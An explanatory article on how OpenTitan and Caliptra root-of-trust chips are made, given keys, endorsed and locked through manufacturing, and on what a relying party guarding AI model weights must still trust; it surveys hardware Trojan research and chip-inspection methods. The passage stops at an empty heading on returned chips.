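# How OpenTitan and Caliptra Chips Are Made, Given Keys and Endorsed, and Whom That Leaves You Trusting

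## What an open root-of-trust chip is and who takes part in making it

A root of trust is the hardware that must work correctly for every later security check in a machine to be reliable. It is usually a small processor with its own memory, either a separate chip or a block inside a larger one, and it starts before nearly everything else. OpenTitan and Caliptra are two root-of-trust designs that anyone may read, copy and manufacture.

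Suppose a company has trained an AI model and stores its encrypted weights, the numbers that training produced, on servers that somebody else runs. A server needs the decryption key to run the model, and the company will send the key only if a security chip in that server first returns a signed report of its identity, its settings and the code it has booted. This report is called an attestation, and the company is called the relying party because it acts on the report.

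The company cannot open the server and look. It receives only a string of bytes with a signature, and a laptop holding a copy of the chip's secrets could produce an equally valid one. The company can learn from the published design how a faithful chip would behave, but not whether the factory built one, who else saw the secrets, who vouched for the chip or who may change its code. Those questions concern the conduct of particular people and firms, so although a public design reduces how much the company must take on trust, the company still needs to know whom it is trusting.

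### What the chip does at power-on

Code that runs early when a computer starts controls whatever runs after it. An attacker who replaces the early code can also deceive any later program that checks for tampering, so the first piece of code must be one that nobody can replace. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) describes the root of trust in this sense, as the foundation for all of a device's other security properties.

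The start-up checks use hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short, fixed-length number computed from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute from a message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

Secure boot refuses to run code that lacks a valid signature. An OpenTitan chip starts by running code in ROM, read-only memory whose contents become permanent at manufacture. According to OpenTitan's security overview, the ROM also contains public keys, which its code uses to verify the first stage stored in flash memory. The company that has the chip made signs this stage, called ROM_EXT, which is the first that can be changed. The boot loader and the kernel run next, and the chip's owner controls both. In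 OpenTitan's logical security model, each stage jumps to the next when it finishes and cannot run again until the chip resets. Before that jump, the early code also locks the parts of the chip that later code should not read or change.

Measured boot records the code a chip loads, whether or not anything refuses it, and Caliptra does this for the larger chip around it. According to the CHIPS Alliance specification, *Caliptra*, revision 2.1, Caliptra is among the first microcontrollers to come out of reset. In passive mode, the larger chip's start-up code waits for a ready signal and then hands over Caliptra's firmware (the software that runs inside the block). Caliptra's ROM verifies the signature on that firmware, hashes it and starts it. From then on, each piece of firmware in the larger chip hashes the next piece and stores the hash, called a measurement, in Caliptra before running that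 piece. Caliptra's ROM can hold at most eight measurements before its main firmware is running. If the larger chip needs more, the specification requires attestation to stay off until the next cold reset. In a newer arrangement, subsystem mode, Caliptra also authorises the rest of the chip's firmware.

For the company with the key, the list of measurements is more useful than secure boot, because it lets the company apply its own idea of acceptable code instead of the signer's. The list's weakness is that Caliptra did not compute most of the hashes itself. CHIPS Alliance includes manipulated measurements sent by the larger chip among the threats to the design.

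### Fuses, device secrets and certificates

A signature proves only that someone holds a private key, so each chip needs keys that no other device has. These keys begin in fuse memory, also called one-time programmable memory, where a bit burned at the factory does not change back. Fuse memory holds secrets, settings and hashes of public keys. It also holds the lifecycle state, which records the chip's stage between raw silicon and retirement and determines how much debug access is open.

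One of those secrets is the unique device secret, or UDS, a long random value that differs from chip to chip. Caliptra keeps its UDS seed encrypted in fuse memory. At each cold start, the hardware decrypts the seed, derives the chip's first identity key from it and wipes the decrypted copy. This calculation cannot feasibly be reversed, and it always gives the same key from the same inputs, so the chip never has to keep the private key in storage.

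The same trick can tie a key to the code that uses it. Both designs follow a scheme called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. In outline, each boot stage computes

next secret = HMAC(current secret, hash of the next code),

where HMAC is a hash that takes a secret key as an extra input. The next stage receives the new secret and never sees the old one. If somebody alters that stage's code, its hash changes, the new secret changes, and so do the keys that come from it. An altered program cannot sign with the original program's key, even on the same chip. Caliptra also mixes in the security state, so opening the chip for debugging changes the later keys too.

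The company still relies on certificates to connect a public key with a real chip. A certificate is a statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation, signed by a certificate authority. A certificate that a key belongs to a genuine chip is called an endorsement. Certificates form a chain in which the maker's authority signs a certificate for the chip's identity key, that key signs one for the next key, and so on down to the key that signs the attestation. A relying party that accepts the top of the chain can check everything below it.

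Anyone who holds the authority's private key can make chips that pass as genuine. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* therefore recommends protecting the authority with a hardware security module (HSM) on an isolated factory network. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that signs with a key without ever releasing it, which makes the key hard to steal. It protects much less against misuse, since someone authorized to operate it may be able to have it certify a public key that belongs to no chip.

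### Earl Grey and Caliptra

Earl Grey is OpenTitan's stand-alone chip, with its own processor, memory and external connections. OpenTitan's datasheet lists 32 KiB of ROM, 1 MiB of flash and 2 KiB of fuse memory, along with circuits for encryption, hashing and random numbers. A second copy of the processor core runs in lockstep with the first, so a fault in either shows up as a mismatch. A hardware key manager derives keys without exposing them to software. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* notes that Earl Grey can implement the full specification of a Trusted Platform Module, the standard security chip in many PCs. The project also offers versions, such as Darjeeling, for building into larger chips.

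Caliptra is only a block within a larger chip. The project's slide deck, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, names processors, graphics processors and solid-state drives in data centers as its targets. CHIPS Alliance's specification gives highest priority to devices that can handle users' unencrypted data, which would include an accelerator running the company's model.

A discrete root-of-trust chip communicates with the processor over wires on the board. CHIPS Alliance judges that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can get around the chip's checks by inserting a device on those wires, and that a root of trust built into the processor is much harder to bypass. This matters in the running example because the operator of the servers has full physical access to them. However, Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package. Building the root of trust into an accelerator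 also means that a server builder has to accept the one its maker provides, whereas the builder can choose who supplies a discrete chip.

OpenTitan dates its start to 2018, when Google launched the project with lowRISC and other partners. lowRISC, a not-for-profit company in Cambridge, England, is the project's steward and employs engineers who maintain the design. Under OpenTitan's governance rules, a Governing Board agrees the technical roadmap and a Technical Committee makes engineering decisions. Caliptra began in the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center hardware designs. Its code and documents now belong to a project of the CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware organisation under the Linux Foundation. The founding companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, make up its technical committee, which settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. Anyone may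 attend the meetings and contribute, but the four seats belong to firms that sell such chips or buy them in bulk, and a company that only relies on an attestation has no vote.

### What the projects publish

Both projects use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and manufacture the design without charge.

According to OpenTitan, its public repository holds the circuit description, scripts, technical documents and software, including the boot code that goes into ROM. The circuit description is written in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which design tools translate into gates and wires. The tests are also public. OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that more than 40,000 run every night, with results on an open dashboard, and that coverage is above 90%. Coverage measures how much of the design the tests exercise, not the share of flaws they would catch. Readers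 can run the design themselves in a simulator or on an FPGA, a chip that users can rewire by loading a file. The main documentation now describes Earl Grey 2, a successor still in development, so OpenTitan directs readers who want the production chip to a separate branch named earlgrey_1.0.0.

Caliptra's public material consists of the specification, the RTL, the ROM code and firmware, and a verification suite. CHIPS Alliance took on oversight of the RTL and the verification suite. The project intends for chip companies to adopt its reference code unmodified.

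A company building a chip based on OpenTitan also needs analog circuits, memory and power circuits from the foundry, and its own software, all of which lowRISC describes as proprietary and typically closed. The analog parts include the noise source used to generate random numbers. OpenTitan publishes the digital wrapper around it, including health checks, but such checks are better at catching a broken noise source than one rigged to produce output that only looks random. CHIPS Alliance says the Caliptra specification does not cover foundry circuits, analog parts, physical countermeasures, or the testing and initialisation of finished chips. Some OpenTitan documents are also private. lowRISC's *Adopting best-in-class secure hardware becomes easier, faster and more affordable* (2026) lists integration guides, checklists and papers for Common Criteria, an international security certification,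 among the materials reserved for members.

The licence also lets a manufacturer change the design and keep the changes to itself, so a chip "based on OpenTitan" may differ from the published design in undisclosed ways. The OpenTitan trademark is stronger evidence, because OpenTitan's *Security* restricts its use to implementations that conform to the project's standards. Caliptra's committee also controls the licensing of the Caliptra name. But neither a repository nor a trademark can show what the foundry fabricated, who wrote the secrets into a given chip or who holds the keys that sign its code.

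### The parties, in order

OpenTitan and Caliptra use different names for the same roles. The table lists these roles in order, from chip design to use. The OpenTitan names come mostly from its logical security model, which distinguishes a Silicon Creator, a Silicon Owner, an Application Provider and an End User. The Caliptra names come from its specification and provisioning guide.

| Party | What it handles | OpenTitan name | Caliptra name |
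|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Public circuit description, ROM code and tests | Project members and contributors | Project contributors |
| Maker | Closed parts and final layout; has the chip built and endorses it | Silicon Creator | Vendor |
| Foundry | Turns the layout into silicon wafers | Silicon foundry, within the Silicon Creator | Foundry |
| OSAT (outsourced assembly and test contractor) | Packages the chips and runs the final tests | OSAT, within the Silicon Creator | OSAT |
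| Provisioning operator | Writes secrets, settings and certificates into each chip | Provisioning entity, within the Silicon Creator | High Volume Manufacturing (HVM) |
| Certificate authority | Signs the endorsement of the chip's identity key | Silicon Creator PKI (public key infrastructure) | Provisioning CA (pCA) |
| Code signers | Hold the private keys that approve firmware | Silicon Creator for ROM_EXT, Silicon Owner for later stages | Vendor and owner, who both sign Caliptra's firmware |
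| System builder | Puts the chip into a server or laptop | Silicon Owner, if it takes ownership | Original design manufacturer (ODM) |
| Owner | Chooses the code after delivery; may add its own certificates | Silicon Owner | Owner |
| Relying party | Checks the attestation and acts on it | None of the four entities | External verifier |

The table has no row for OpenTitan's Application Provider, which supplies programs that run on top of the owner's software. These programs have the least privilege on the chip, and changing them does not change the maker's or the owner's identity.

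These are roles, and one firm may fill several. OpenTitan describes a maker that designs, fabricates, tests and provisions everything itself. It also describes a chip whose maker and owner are the same firm, much like an ordinary Trusted Platform Module, whose software customers cannot change. A SIM card company might join at the end of manufacture and then act as the owner. With fewer firms involved, the relying party has less to investigate, but fewer people are in a position to notice if one of the firms cheats. Today the work is divided, with Nuvoton producing Earl Grey chips and Google putting them in Chromebooks.

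In the running example, the company owns the model, but the chip's owner is probably the operator of the servers, from whom the company wants to keep the weights. A genuine chip may therefore be running code that the operator chose, so proof that the chip is genuine would be a poor reason on its own to release the key. CHIPS Alliance requires Caliptra to attest to the owner's key so that an outside verifier can see who approved the firmware.

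The logical security model counts the foundry and the OSAT as parts of the Silicon Creator, but OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* treats both as untrusted for keeping certain secrets. The second view is more useful to a relying party, because an honest maker can still have a contractor who copies keys.

Caliptra's documents leave this part of the work largely to the vendor. The specification calls operational security during manufacturing critical, because an eavesdropper in the factory could steal the secret from which a chip's identity is derived, but it declares the subject out of scope. The provisioning guide gives a sequence of steps, but CHIPS Alliance doesn't require any of them for use of the Caliptra trademark. The company therefore has to ask the vendor how it protected those secrets.

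## Checking that the fabricated chip matches the published design

A foundry cannot make a chip directly from RTL, the published circuit description. The chip's maker must first turn the RTL into a drawing of every transistor and wire, using software, cell libraries and ready-made blocks that mostly belong to other companies. So even a maker who copies the public design faithfully sends the foundry much that the public has never seen, and an attacker has several chances to add something more.

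### From circuit description to wafer

In the first step, synthesis, a program turns the RTL into a netlist, which is a list of logic gates and the connections between them. It picks the gates from the foundry's library of standard cells, small ready-made circuits such as an inverter or a flip-flop (which stores one bit). The same RTL gives different netlists with different libraries, tools and settings, so an outsider cannot expect a netlist built from the repository to match the maker's gate for gate. The maker can use software called an equivalence checker to prove that the netlist and RTL compute the same thing, but an outsider would need the maker's netlist to do this.

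Engineers then add test circuits, which usually connect the flip-flops into long chains so that a factory tester can shift a pattern in, run the chip for a cycle and shift the result out. The factory needs these circuits to find defective chips quickly, but they can also be used to read or set almost any bit, so a chip must lock its test access before it holds secrets.

During layout, software places the cells, routes the wires and adds the memories, fuse memory and analog blocks. It follows the foundry's process design kit (PDK), a confidential set of rules and cell drawings for one manufacturing process. The output is a file of geometric shapes, usually in GDSII format. The foundry adjusts the shapes to suit its optics, orders masks with the adjusted shapes, and uses the masks to print each layer of the wafers.

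| Step | What enters out of public view | Who could change the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Standard cells, tool settings, secret constants | Maker's engineers, suppliers of design software |
| Test insertion | Test chains and their controls | Maker's engineers or a design contractor |
| Layout | Memory, fuse and analog blocks, the PDK | The same people, and suppliers of the blocks |
| Masks | The foundry's corrections to the shapes | Anyone who can edit the file in transit or at the foundry, and the mask shop |
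| Wafers | The process recipe, including doping | The foundry's process engineers |

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who changes the design file by replacing one standard cell with another from the same library. A foundry employee with access to the files could do this alone, and so could an outsider who intercepts the upload. The ordinary production line would then build the change into the chip.

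### What is public about Earl Grey

OpenTitan keeps the earlgrey_1.0.0 branch for the production chip, but the branch can still change after tapeout, when the maker sends the design for manufacture. A buyer who wants an exact comparison should ask Nuvoton which commit (one fixed version of the code) it used and whether it made repairs directly in the layout.

The tapeout date is also slightly uncertain. OpenTitan froze the RTL in June 2023. Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023) describes the planned next steps as a physical layout, a small batch of engineering samples, and then volume production. OpenTitan's project history dates the tapeout to November 2023, whereas Electronic Design's *Open for Business* (2024) puts it in the middle of that year. Validated chips followed in February 2024 and production fabrication in February 2025. A buyer who examines an engineering sample learns little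 about a production chip unless Nuvoton confirms that both came from the same masks.

The foundry and the process are not public. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) advertises a "fully transparent design and origin" but gives neither the factory nor the process node, the figure in nanometres that labels a manufacturing generation. A buyer would especially want to know the node, because it affects how well cells can be told apart under a microscope.

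The Analog Sensor Top is the most important closed part of the production chip besides the foundry's memories. According to OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification*, this block generates the chip's clocks, internal power supplies, main reset and raw random bits, and contains the sensors that should detect physical tampering.

The specification describes the block's connections in detail, but Nuvoton controls most of the countermeasures through registers, which the boot ROM fills from fuse memory in a production chip. Fuse settings should also determine what the ROM does when a sensor raises an alert, and the recommended options range from halting at once to doing nothing. A chip could therefore match the published logic exactly and still fail to respond to an attack.

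### Secrets built into the circuit

Some of the published logic is meant to differ from the production chip. This includes netlist constants, which are values the maker builds into the gates, so every chip of a class has the same ones. Both projects use them to protect the contents of fuse memory. People who program or test chips may see what goes into the fuses, and an expert with the right equipment may be able to read the fuses afterwards. If the chip combines the fuse value with a second secret in the gates, the fuse value alone isn't enough to compute the chip's keys.

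For the taped-out release, OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* gives a derivation that, in outline, is

creator root key = KDF(device root key, hardware revision secret, other inputs),

where KDF is a one-way key derivation function. The device root key comes from fuse memory and differs from chip to chip, whereas the hardware revision secret is the same in all of them, and the maker chooses it before tapeout. Caliptra likewise has a built-in key that hides the UDS seed.

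OpenTitan's repository contains working values for its constants because the design would not simulate without them. OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* therefore tells the maker to regenerate them before tapeout, including the keys that scramble fuse memory. Schaffner, in *[reggen/topgen] Add support for generating random netlist constants*, describes the tool for this, which collects the constants, fills them with random data and can repeat the result from a seed. For the fuse-related constants, the seed comes from a configuration file unless somebody overrides it, according to OpenTitan's *Design-related Tooling Scripts*. If a maker forgot to replace the published seed, the constants meant to be secret would be public for every chip, and a buyer could not easily tell.

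Netlist constants are hidden from software on the chip, but anyone who holds the seed or runs the synthesis can read them. The foundry and the mask shop can too, in principle, because the layout they receive contains the gates. A laboratory that takes one chip apart may also recover the constants for the whole class of chips.

A leak of the constant doesn't by itself give the attacker any chip's keys, because deriving them also requires that chip's fuse values. But someone who had copied fuse contents at the test contractor could then compute keys for all the chips that passed through. The maker could not replace the constant in existing chips, and would need new masks to change it in future ones.

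The constants also make an outside check harder. Synthesis tools fold a constant into the logic around it. Schaffner's *[otp_ctrl] Statically precompute hashed tokens from netlist constants* deliberately uses this effect for the token that unlocks a raw chip. A laboratory comparing gates with the public RTL would find differences there and could not tell a legitimate constant from a malicious change unless the maker disclosed the value, which would add another party that could leak it.

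### How small a malicious change can be

*How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Hardware Trojans* (Paar, 2022) defines a hardware Trojan as a malicious change to a chip that adds or removes functionality. The change needn't involve extra parts. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Georg Becker, Christof Paar and two colleagues left the wiring unchanged and altered only the doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts. The wrong dopant in a few places can make a gate give a constant output without changing its shape.

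They applied this to a random number generator derived from Intel's, fixing many of its internal bits. Guessing its output should take about 2^128 attempts. In one version it took about 2^32, or roughly four billion, which a computer can make quickly. The numbers still passed statistical tests. If a chip made its own keys from such numbers, the attacker could guess them.

The generator's built-in self-test did not help either. Such a test compresses a long series of results into a short signature and compares it with the expected one. Many different series produce the same signature, and *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) explains how an attacker can choose a modification that still produces the expected signature. Extra detection circuits have a related weakness, because the attacker can alter them too.

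*A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (Kaiyuan Yang, Matthew Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a different attack, which adds a tiny capacitor circuit to an empty spot in a finished layout. Each time a nearby wire switches, the capacitor gains a little charge, which leaks away in normal use. If a program switches the wire rapidly enough, the capacitor fills and the circuit flips the bit that records whether the processor is running privileged code. The team fabricated a working chip with this circuit, and ordinary benchmark programs did not trigger the attack. Functional tests check for wrong digital behaviour, which the circuit does not cause until the attacker's program runs.

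### Comparing a chip with its layout

These attacks leave inspection as the main defence. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested inspection on four chips, made in 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes, whose design files the researchers had. As Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains, they could not alter finished chips, so one team secretly altered the design files instead and another looked for places where the chips and files differed.

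The searching team milled and etched away the silicon from the back until the lowest layer was visible, then took thousands of pictures of it with a scanning electron microscope (SEM). Software stitched the pictures together, aligned them with the GDSII file and cut out each cell. Where the file showed only filler, the software checked for vias, the small vertical contacts that working cells have. Elsewhere it compared each cell with a reference picture of the cell type specified in the file.

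| Process | Cells | Area imaged | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 h |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 h |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 h |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 h |

The method found 37 of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, with 517 false alarms, few enough for a person to check by hand. It found every added cell, which is encouraging for detecting attacks like A2 that use empty space. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. The team expected cleaner images and better algorithms to find the three missed replacements.

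Dorschel and colleagues, however, reanalyzed the same images and found that vias alone cannot distinguish some cells with different functions. They averaged up to 50 images of each cell type to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias. At 28 nm, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical patterns. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one such pair each, and in the 65 nm library the closest pair was nearly identical. In most pairs, the two cells do opposite things, such as a buffer, which passes a bit on, and an inverter, which flips it. A sharper image of the same layer would not help, because the vias themselves do not differ.

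To find out how much damage this could do, they laid out Ibex, the open processor core that OpenTitan also uses. Two swaps at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, were enough to make the core treat all code as fully privileged. An attacker could then bypass secure boot or read keys that the software is supposed to protect. They verified the circuits in simulation but did not manufacture them. Earl Grey's lockstep check should expose a change to one copy of the core, but an attacker who can edit the file can change both copies.

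This particular Trojan would be easy to discover in use, because any program that tried a forbidden access would succeed. A version that waits for a secret trigger would need many more swaps. Designers can also make such swaps visible by avoiding cells that look alike. When the team told the design tools to avoid the nine cell types in the five 28 nm pairs, the chip's area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would look different from every permitted cell. Earl Grey's tapeout came more than two years before this result, and whether its layout happens to avoid such pairs is not public.

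Neither study covers doping. Dorschel and colleagues note that some electron microscope techniques show dopants, but they expect uniform images of a whole chip to be costly and difficult. Both studies also assume that the design file contained no Trojan when it left the maker. If the maker had put one in the file, the chip could still match it perfectly.

The size of the chips that contain Caliptra is a further obstacle. At the 28 nm rate of about 37 hours per square millimetre, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or more than three years, to photograph an 800 mm² AI accelerator. A laboratory could photograph just the Caliptra block, but it would then miss changes in the surrounding circuits, including those that send Caliptra the hashes it signs.

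### Looking through the back with infrared light

Near-infrared light passes through silicon, so a camera can see into a chip from the back without destroying it, provided the package leaves that side exposed. Andrew "bunnie" Huang used this technique on the Baochip-1x, a mostly open 22 nm chip he helped design, in *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026). He wanted to know whether a chip could contain hidden memory. A few extra kilobytes would not noticeably change its size or power use, and they could stay invisible to software until an attacker unlocked them with a secret sequence of writes.

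Infrared light shows each block of memory on a 22 nm chip and the column circuits along the block's edge, but it cannot resolve individual memory cells. Huang counted the blocks and found that they matched the public source code. An extra block or extra columns would be obvious even with a home setup.

Extra rows of memory are harder to detect. Huang thinks an attacker who can modify the foundry's own memory design might hide a row within the noise of the image, and he suggests examining suspicious structures with an electron microscope. He estimates that inspection reduces the hidden memory a buyer has to worry about from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes at most.

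This is much coarser than an electron microscope picture and would not reveal a swapped gate or changed doping, but the buyer can inspect the very chip that will go into the machine. Laboratories have begun to apply similar methods to other open designs. Fraunhofer IIS's *Transparent, customizable, post-quantum secure, and CRA-compliant* describes reverse engineering of a RISC-V security chip with optical and infrared microscopes. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* covers how well OpenTitan's production chips resist physical attack, not whether they match their layout.

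### What a buyer can do

A buyer can start with the boot ROM. OpenTitan's build system is designed to produce reproducible results, so a buyer with the right version of the source, the maker's configuration and the same compiler should be able to rebuild the ROM and compare it with the chip's. If the maker had weakened the signature check, for example, the two would not match. Such changes are a realistic concern because the licence allows makers to keep them private.

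Reading the ROM's actual contents is the difficult part. Software can read the ROM only if the chip allows it, and even then the buyer depends on the suspect processor to return the true bytes. Photographing the ROM avoids this problem but destroys the chip. The photographs may also show only scrambled data, since OpenTitan's datasheet for the successor chip, Earl Grey 2, lists a cipher for the ROM's data and addresses. Even if the ROM is correct, that is no evidence that the gates executing its code match the published design.

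To check the gates, the buyer needs sample chips, a laboratory with an electron microscope and the final layout. lowRISC notes that Nuvoton's Earl Grey chips are not sold on the open market, but a buyer could remove some from Chromebooks bought in ordinary shops. This is safer than accepting samples from the maker, who could send only chips that match the design. The layout is harder to obtain because it contains confidential material belonging to the foundry and Nuvoton. In practice, an independent laboratory would have to examine the layout under a confidentiality agreement and publish only its findings.

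Even then, the examination destroys the chips that it clears. Suppose a buyer has N chips, k of them altered, and destroys n chosen at random, using a method that never misses an alteration. The chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 10 chips in 1,000 are altered and the buyer destroys 20, P is about 18%. Reaching 95% means destroying 258. If only one chip is altered, destroying 20 gives a 2% chance and 95% takes 950 chips, which leaves the buyer with 50.

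A clean sample makes it unlikely that a large share of the batch is bad, but it doesn't show that any particular remaining chip is good. If ten chips were altered and the sample missed them, all ten are among the 980 that remain, and the chance that any given one of those is bad has risen from 1.00% to 1.02%.

If the attacker changed the masks, every chip made with them is altered, so k equals N and destroying just one chip is enough to detect the change, provided the microscope can see it. Altering only a few chips at the foundry would normally take a separate set of masks, which is expensive. Swapping a few finished chips for counterfeits during packaging or shipping costs far less, and destructive sampling is poor at catching it. The company in the running example is even worse off, because the server operator owns the chips and could offer genuine ones for inspection while keeping the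 others running.

### How far openness helps

Google describes the production chips as "transparent and independently verifiable", which is largely fair for the logical design. Anyone can search the RTL for mistakes, and this is becoming easier. *Mjolnir* (2026), for example, uses AI agents to find and reproduce vulnerabilities in root-of-trust firmware and RTL. Public source also gives physical inspectors a reference to compare the chip with. Huang could use a count of memory blocks as a check only because he knew how many there should be. With a closed chip, the buyer would have to trust the maker for that number too.

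Attackers can read the published design too, which is partly why Dorschel and colleagues could target a few gates in Ibex. Publishing the design probably adds only a modest risk, since a foundry also receives the complete layout of closed chips and could work out where the privilege check is.

With open layout software and open process design kits, outsiders could repeat the steps from RTL to layout themselves, though they would still have to establish that the foundry used that layout. *Open Se Cura* reports measurements from selected OpenTitan components in 16 nm silicon, on a platform that lets designers use such software and kits.

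For the existing Earl Grey chip, the useful disclosures would have to come from Nuvoton: the foundry and process, the exact commit, a hash of the file it submitted, and the findings of a laboratory that compared production chips with that file. Dorschel and colleagues put procedural controls before any microscope work, especially authenticated submission of the layout, strict limits on who can open it, and a log of every change. A buyer can ask for evidence of these controls without owning a chip.

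## Locking chips as they move between foundry, test and packaging

A maker has to leave a chip's test circuits open for the factory and close them before the chip holds keys. In between, the chip may go from the foundry to a test site, then to a packaging contractor (OSAT), and then to whoever writes its secrets. OpenTitan and Caliptra open and close access in stages along this route, and record each stage in fuse memory so that a chip cannot return to an earlier one.

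A circuit called the lifecycle controller enforces the stages. Trippel, Munjal and colleagues write in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem* that Caliptra's designers based their controller on OpenTitan's, so the two work in much the same way. Caliptra includes the controller only in subsystem mode; in passive mode the larger chip must supply its own. Earl Grey also contains the controller, according to OpenTitan's *Life Cycle Controller Technical Specification*, but details such as the exact fuse encoding may differ from the main documentation.

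### Changing a chip's state

At power-on, the controller reads the chip's state from fuse memory and allows only the functions permitted in that state. It controls access to processor debugging and to the test circuits separately. Debugging lets an outsider stop the processor, read its memory and change what it does, usually through JTAG, a standard test connection. Some states also open back doors into flash and fuse memory, and others stop the processor from running any code.

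To change the state, a tester sends the controller the name of the new state and, in most cases, a 128-bit token that works like a password. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, the controller then burns a mark into a counter, hashes the token, and compares the result three times with a stored hash. If all three comparisons match, it burns the new state into the fuses. The chip is then unusable until its next reset, whether or not the request succeeded.

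The counter has room for 24 marks, and both failed and successful changes use them up. An attacker therefore gets at most 24 guesses at a number with 2^128 possible values. Cutting the power during the comparison doesn't restore a guess, because the controller burns the mark before it starts comparing.

The fuse encoding also makes it hard to move a chip back to an earlier state. In the development version, each state is a pattern across 20 fuse words, and an earlier state requires blank bits where the chip already has burned bits. For the same reason, a chip in "production end" can never enter the state for returned chips.

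### From wafer to finished chip

A new chip starts in a raw state, with blank fuses. It runs no code and accepts little except the raw unlock token. The wafer tester sends this token to move the chip to a test-unlocked state, which gives the tester full access. The tester can then find defects, calibrate the analog circuits, and write a device ID and the tokens for later steps.

Before the wafer travels to the OSAT, the tester can put each chip in a test-locked state, which is as closed as the raw state. The OSAT unlocks the chip with the test unlock token, tests it after packaging, and can lock it again before it is shipped again. OpenTitan's encoding allows up to seven such locks. Locking for transport is optional in OpenTitan, so a buyer has to ask whether the maker did it.

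A test exit token ends testing. An OpenTitan chip then enters the development, production or production end state, and the maker can write its root secrets only in those states. Caliptra has a separate manufacturing state for writing the unique device secret, and needs another token to move from that state to production.

| State | Purpose | Runs code | Processor debugging | Test circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
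| Raw | New chip | No | Closed | Closed |
| Test unlocked | Finding defects | Yes | Open | Open |
| Test locked | Transport | No | Closed | Closed |
| Development (OpenTitan) | Writing software | Yes | Open | Closed |
| Manufacturing (Caliptra) | Writing secrets | Yes | Caliptra's closed without a token; the larger chip's may be open | Closed without a token |
| Production | Normal use | Yes | Closed; Caliptra allows a signed unlock | Closed; Caliptra allows a signed unlock for the larger chip's |
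| Production end | Normal use, no return | Yes | Closed; Caliptra's documents disagree about a signed unlock | As for debugging |
| RMA | Analysis of a returned chip | Yes | Open | Open |
| Scrap | Disposal | No | Closed | Closed |

The controller's own port works in every state, so anyone holding the chip can read its current state. If the fuse pattern matches no state, the controller treats the chip as invalid and disables it.

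OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* allows a chip to be moved to the scrap state without a token or the owner's consent, so anyone who can reach the port can destroy the chip. For the same move, Caliptra also requires a signal on a physical pin. The server operator in the running example could probably supply that signal, but destroying a chip would not reveal the model's key.

### Who learns the tokens

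The netlist contains only a hash of the raw unlock token, as a constant, so the foundry can't work out the token from the layout. But whoever tests the wafers needs the token itself, which unlocks every raw chip of the design. A thief who learned it could unlock the chips on a stolen raw wafer. The wafer would hold no device secrets, and the thief would still need someone to endorse any keys the chips generated.

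CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) requires each company that builds Caliptra into a chip to choose its own raw unlock token, and the project supplies a script for doing so. The specification also describes a temporary unlock for early tests, which needs only the token's hash. The foundry, or a laboratory that had photographed the gates, might be able to use this unlock. The damage should be small, since the unlock works on a blank chip and ends at the next reset. OpenTitan restricts the equivalent feature to test chips.

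The test unlock and test exit tokens are in fuse memory, and the maker decides whether each chip gets its own. According to OpenTitan's provisioning specification, unlock tokens reach each die in cleartext. A technician who controls the test equipment, or someone who taps its cable, can copy them. Storing only a hash on the chip doesn't prevent this, because the chip has to receive the real token to check it. The transport lock therefore protects against someone who steals chips in transit, but not against dishonest staff at either end.

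If a batch of 10,000 chips shares one test unlock token, a single leak lets a thief unlock all of them while they are locked for transport. If each chip has its own token, the thief needs the record for each chip, but the maker has to keep a database that matches tokens to device IDs. In OpenTitan's scheme, a local server with an HSM can collect the tokens at one site and send them encrypted to a cloud service, and a server at the next site supplies them to the tester. OpenTitan also requires the manufacturer to document how it uses and rotates tokens, and a buyer can ask for that document.

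An unlocked test chip has no identity keys to steal, but it may hold a secret that is nearly as useful. OpenTitan's manufacturing test plan has the tester write this 32-byte secret into a protected part of flash, and the endorsing equipment later uses it to help recognise the chip. In most test-unlocked states, the flash back door could expose the secret. A thief who read it might be able to pass off a laptop as the chip and obtain a certificate for the laptop's key. The controller closes the back door in the last test-unlocked state so that the maker can write the secret safely in that state, but the published test writes it in the first one.

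Unlocking a chip in transit leaves evidence. If the chip left the foundry in the first test-locked state, a thief who unlocks it can only relock it in the second, and the counter will have gone up. The OSAT can detect this by comparing the chip's state and counter on arrival with the shipping record. This check can't detect a dishonest tester who misuses a chip while it is legitimately unlocked.

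### Returning a chip to its maker

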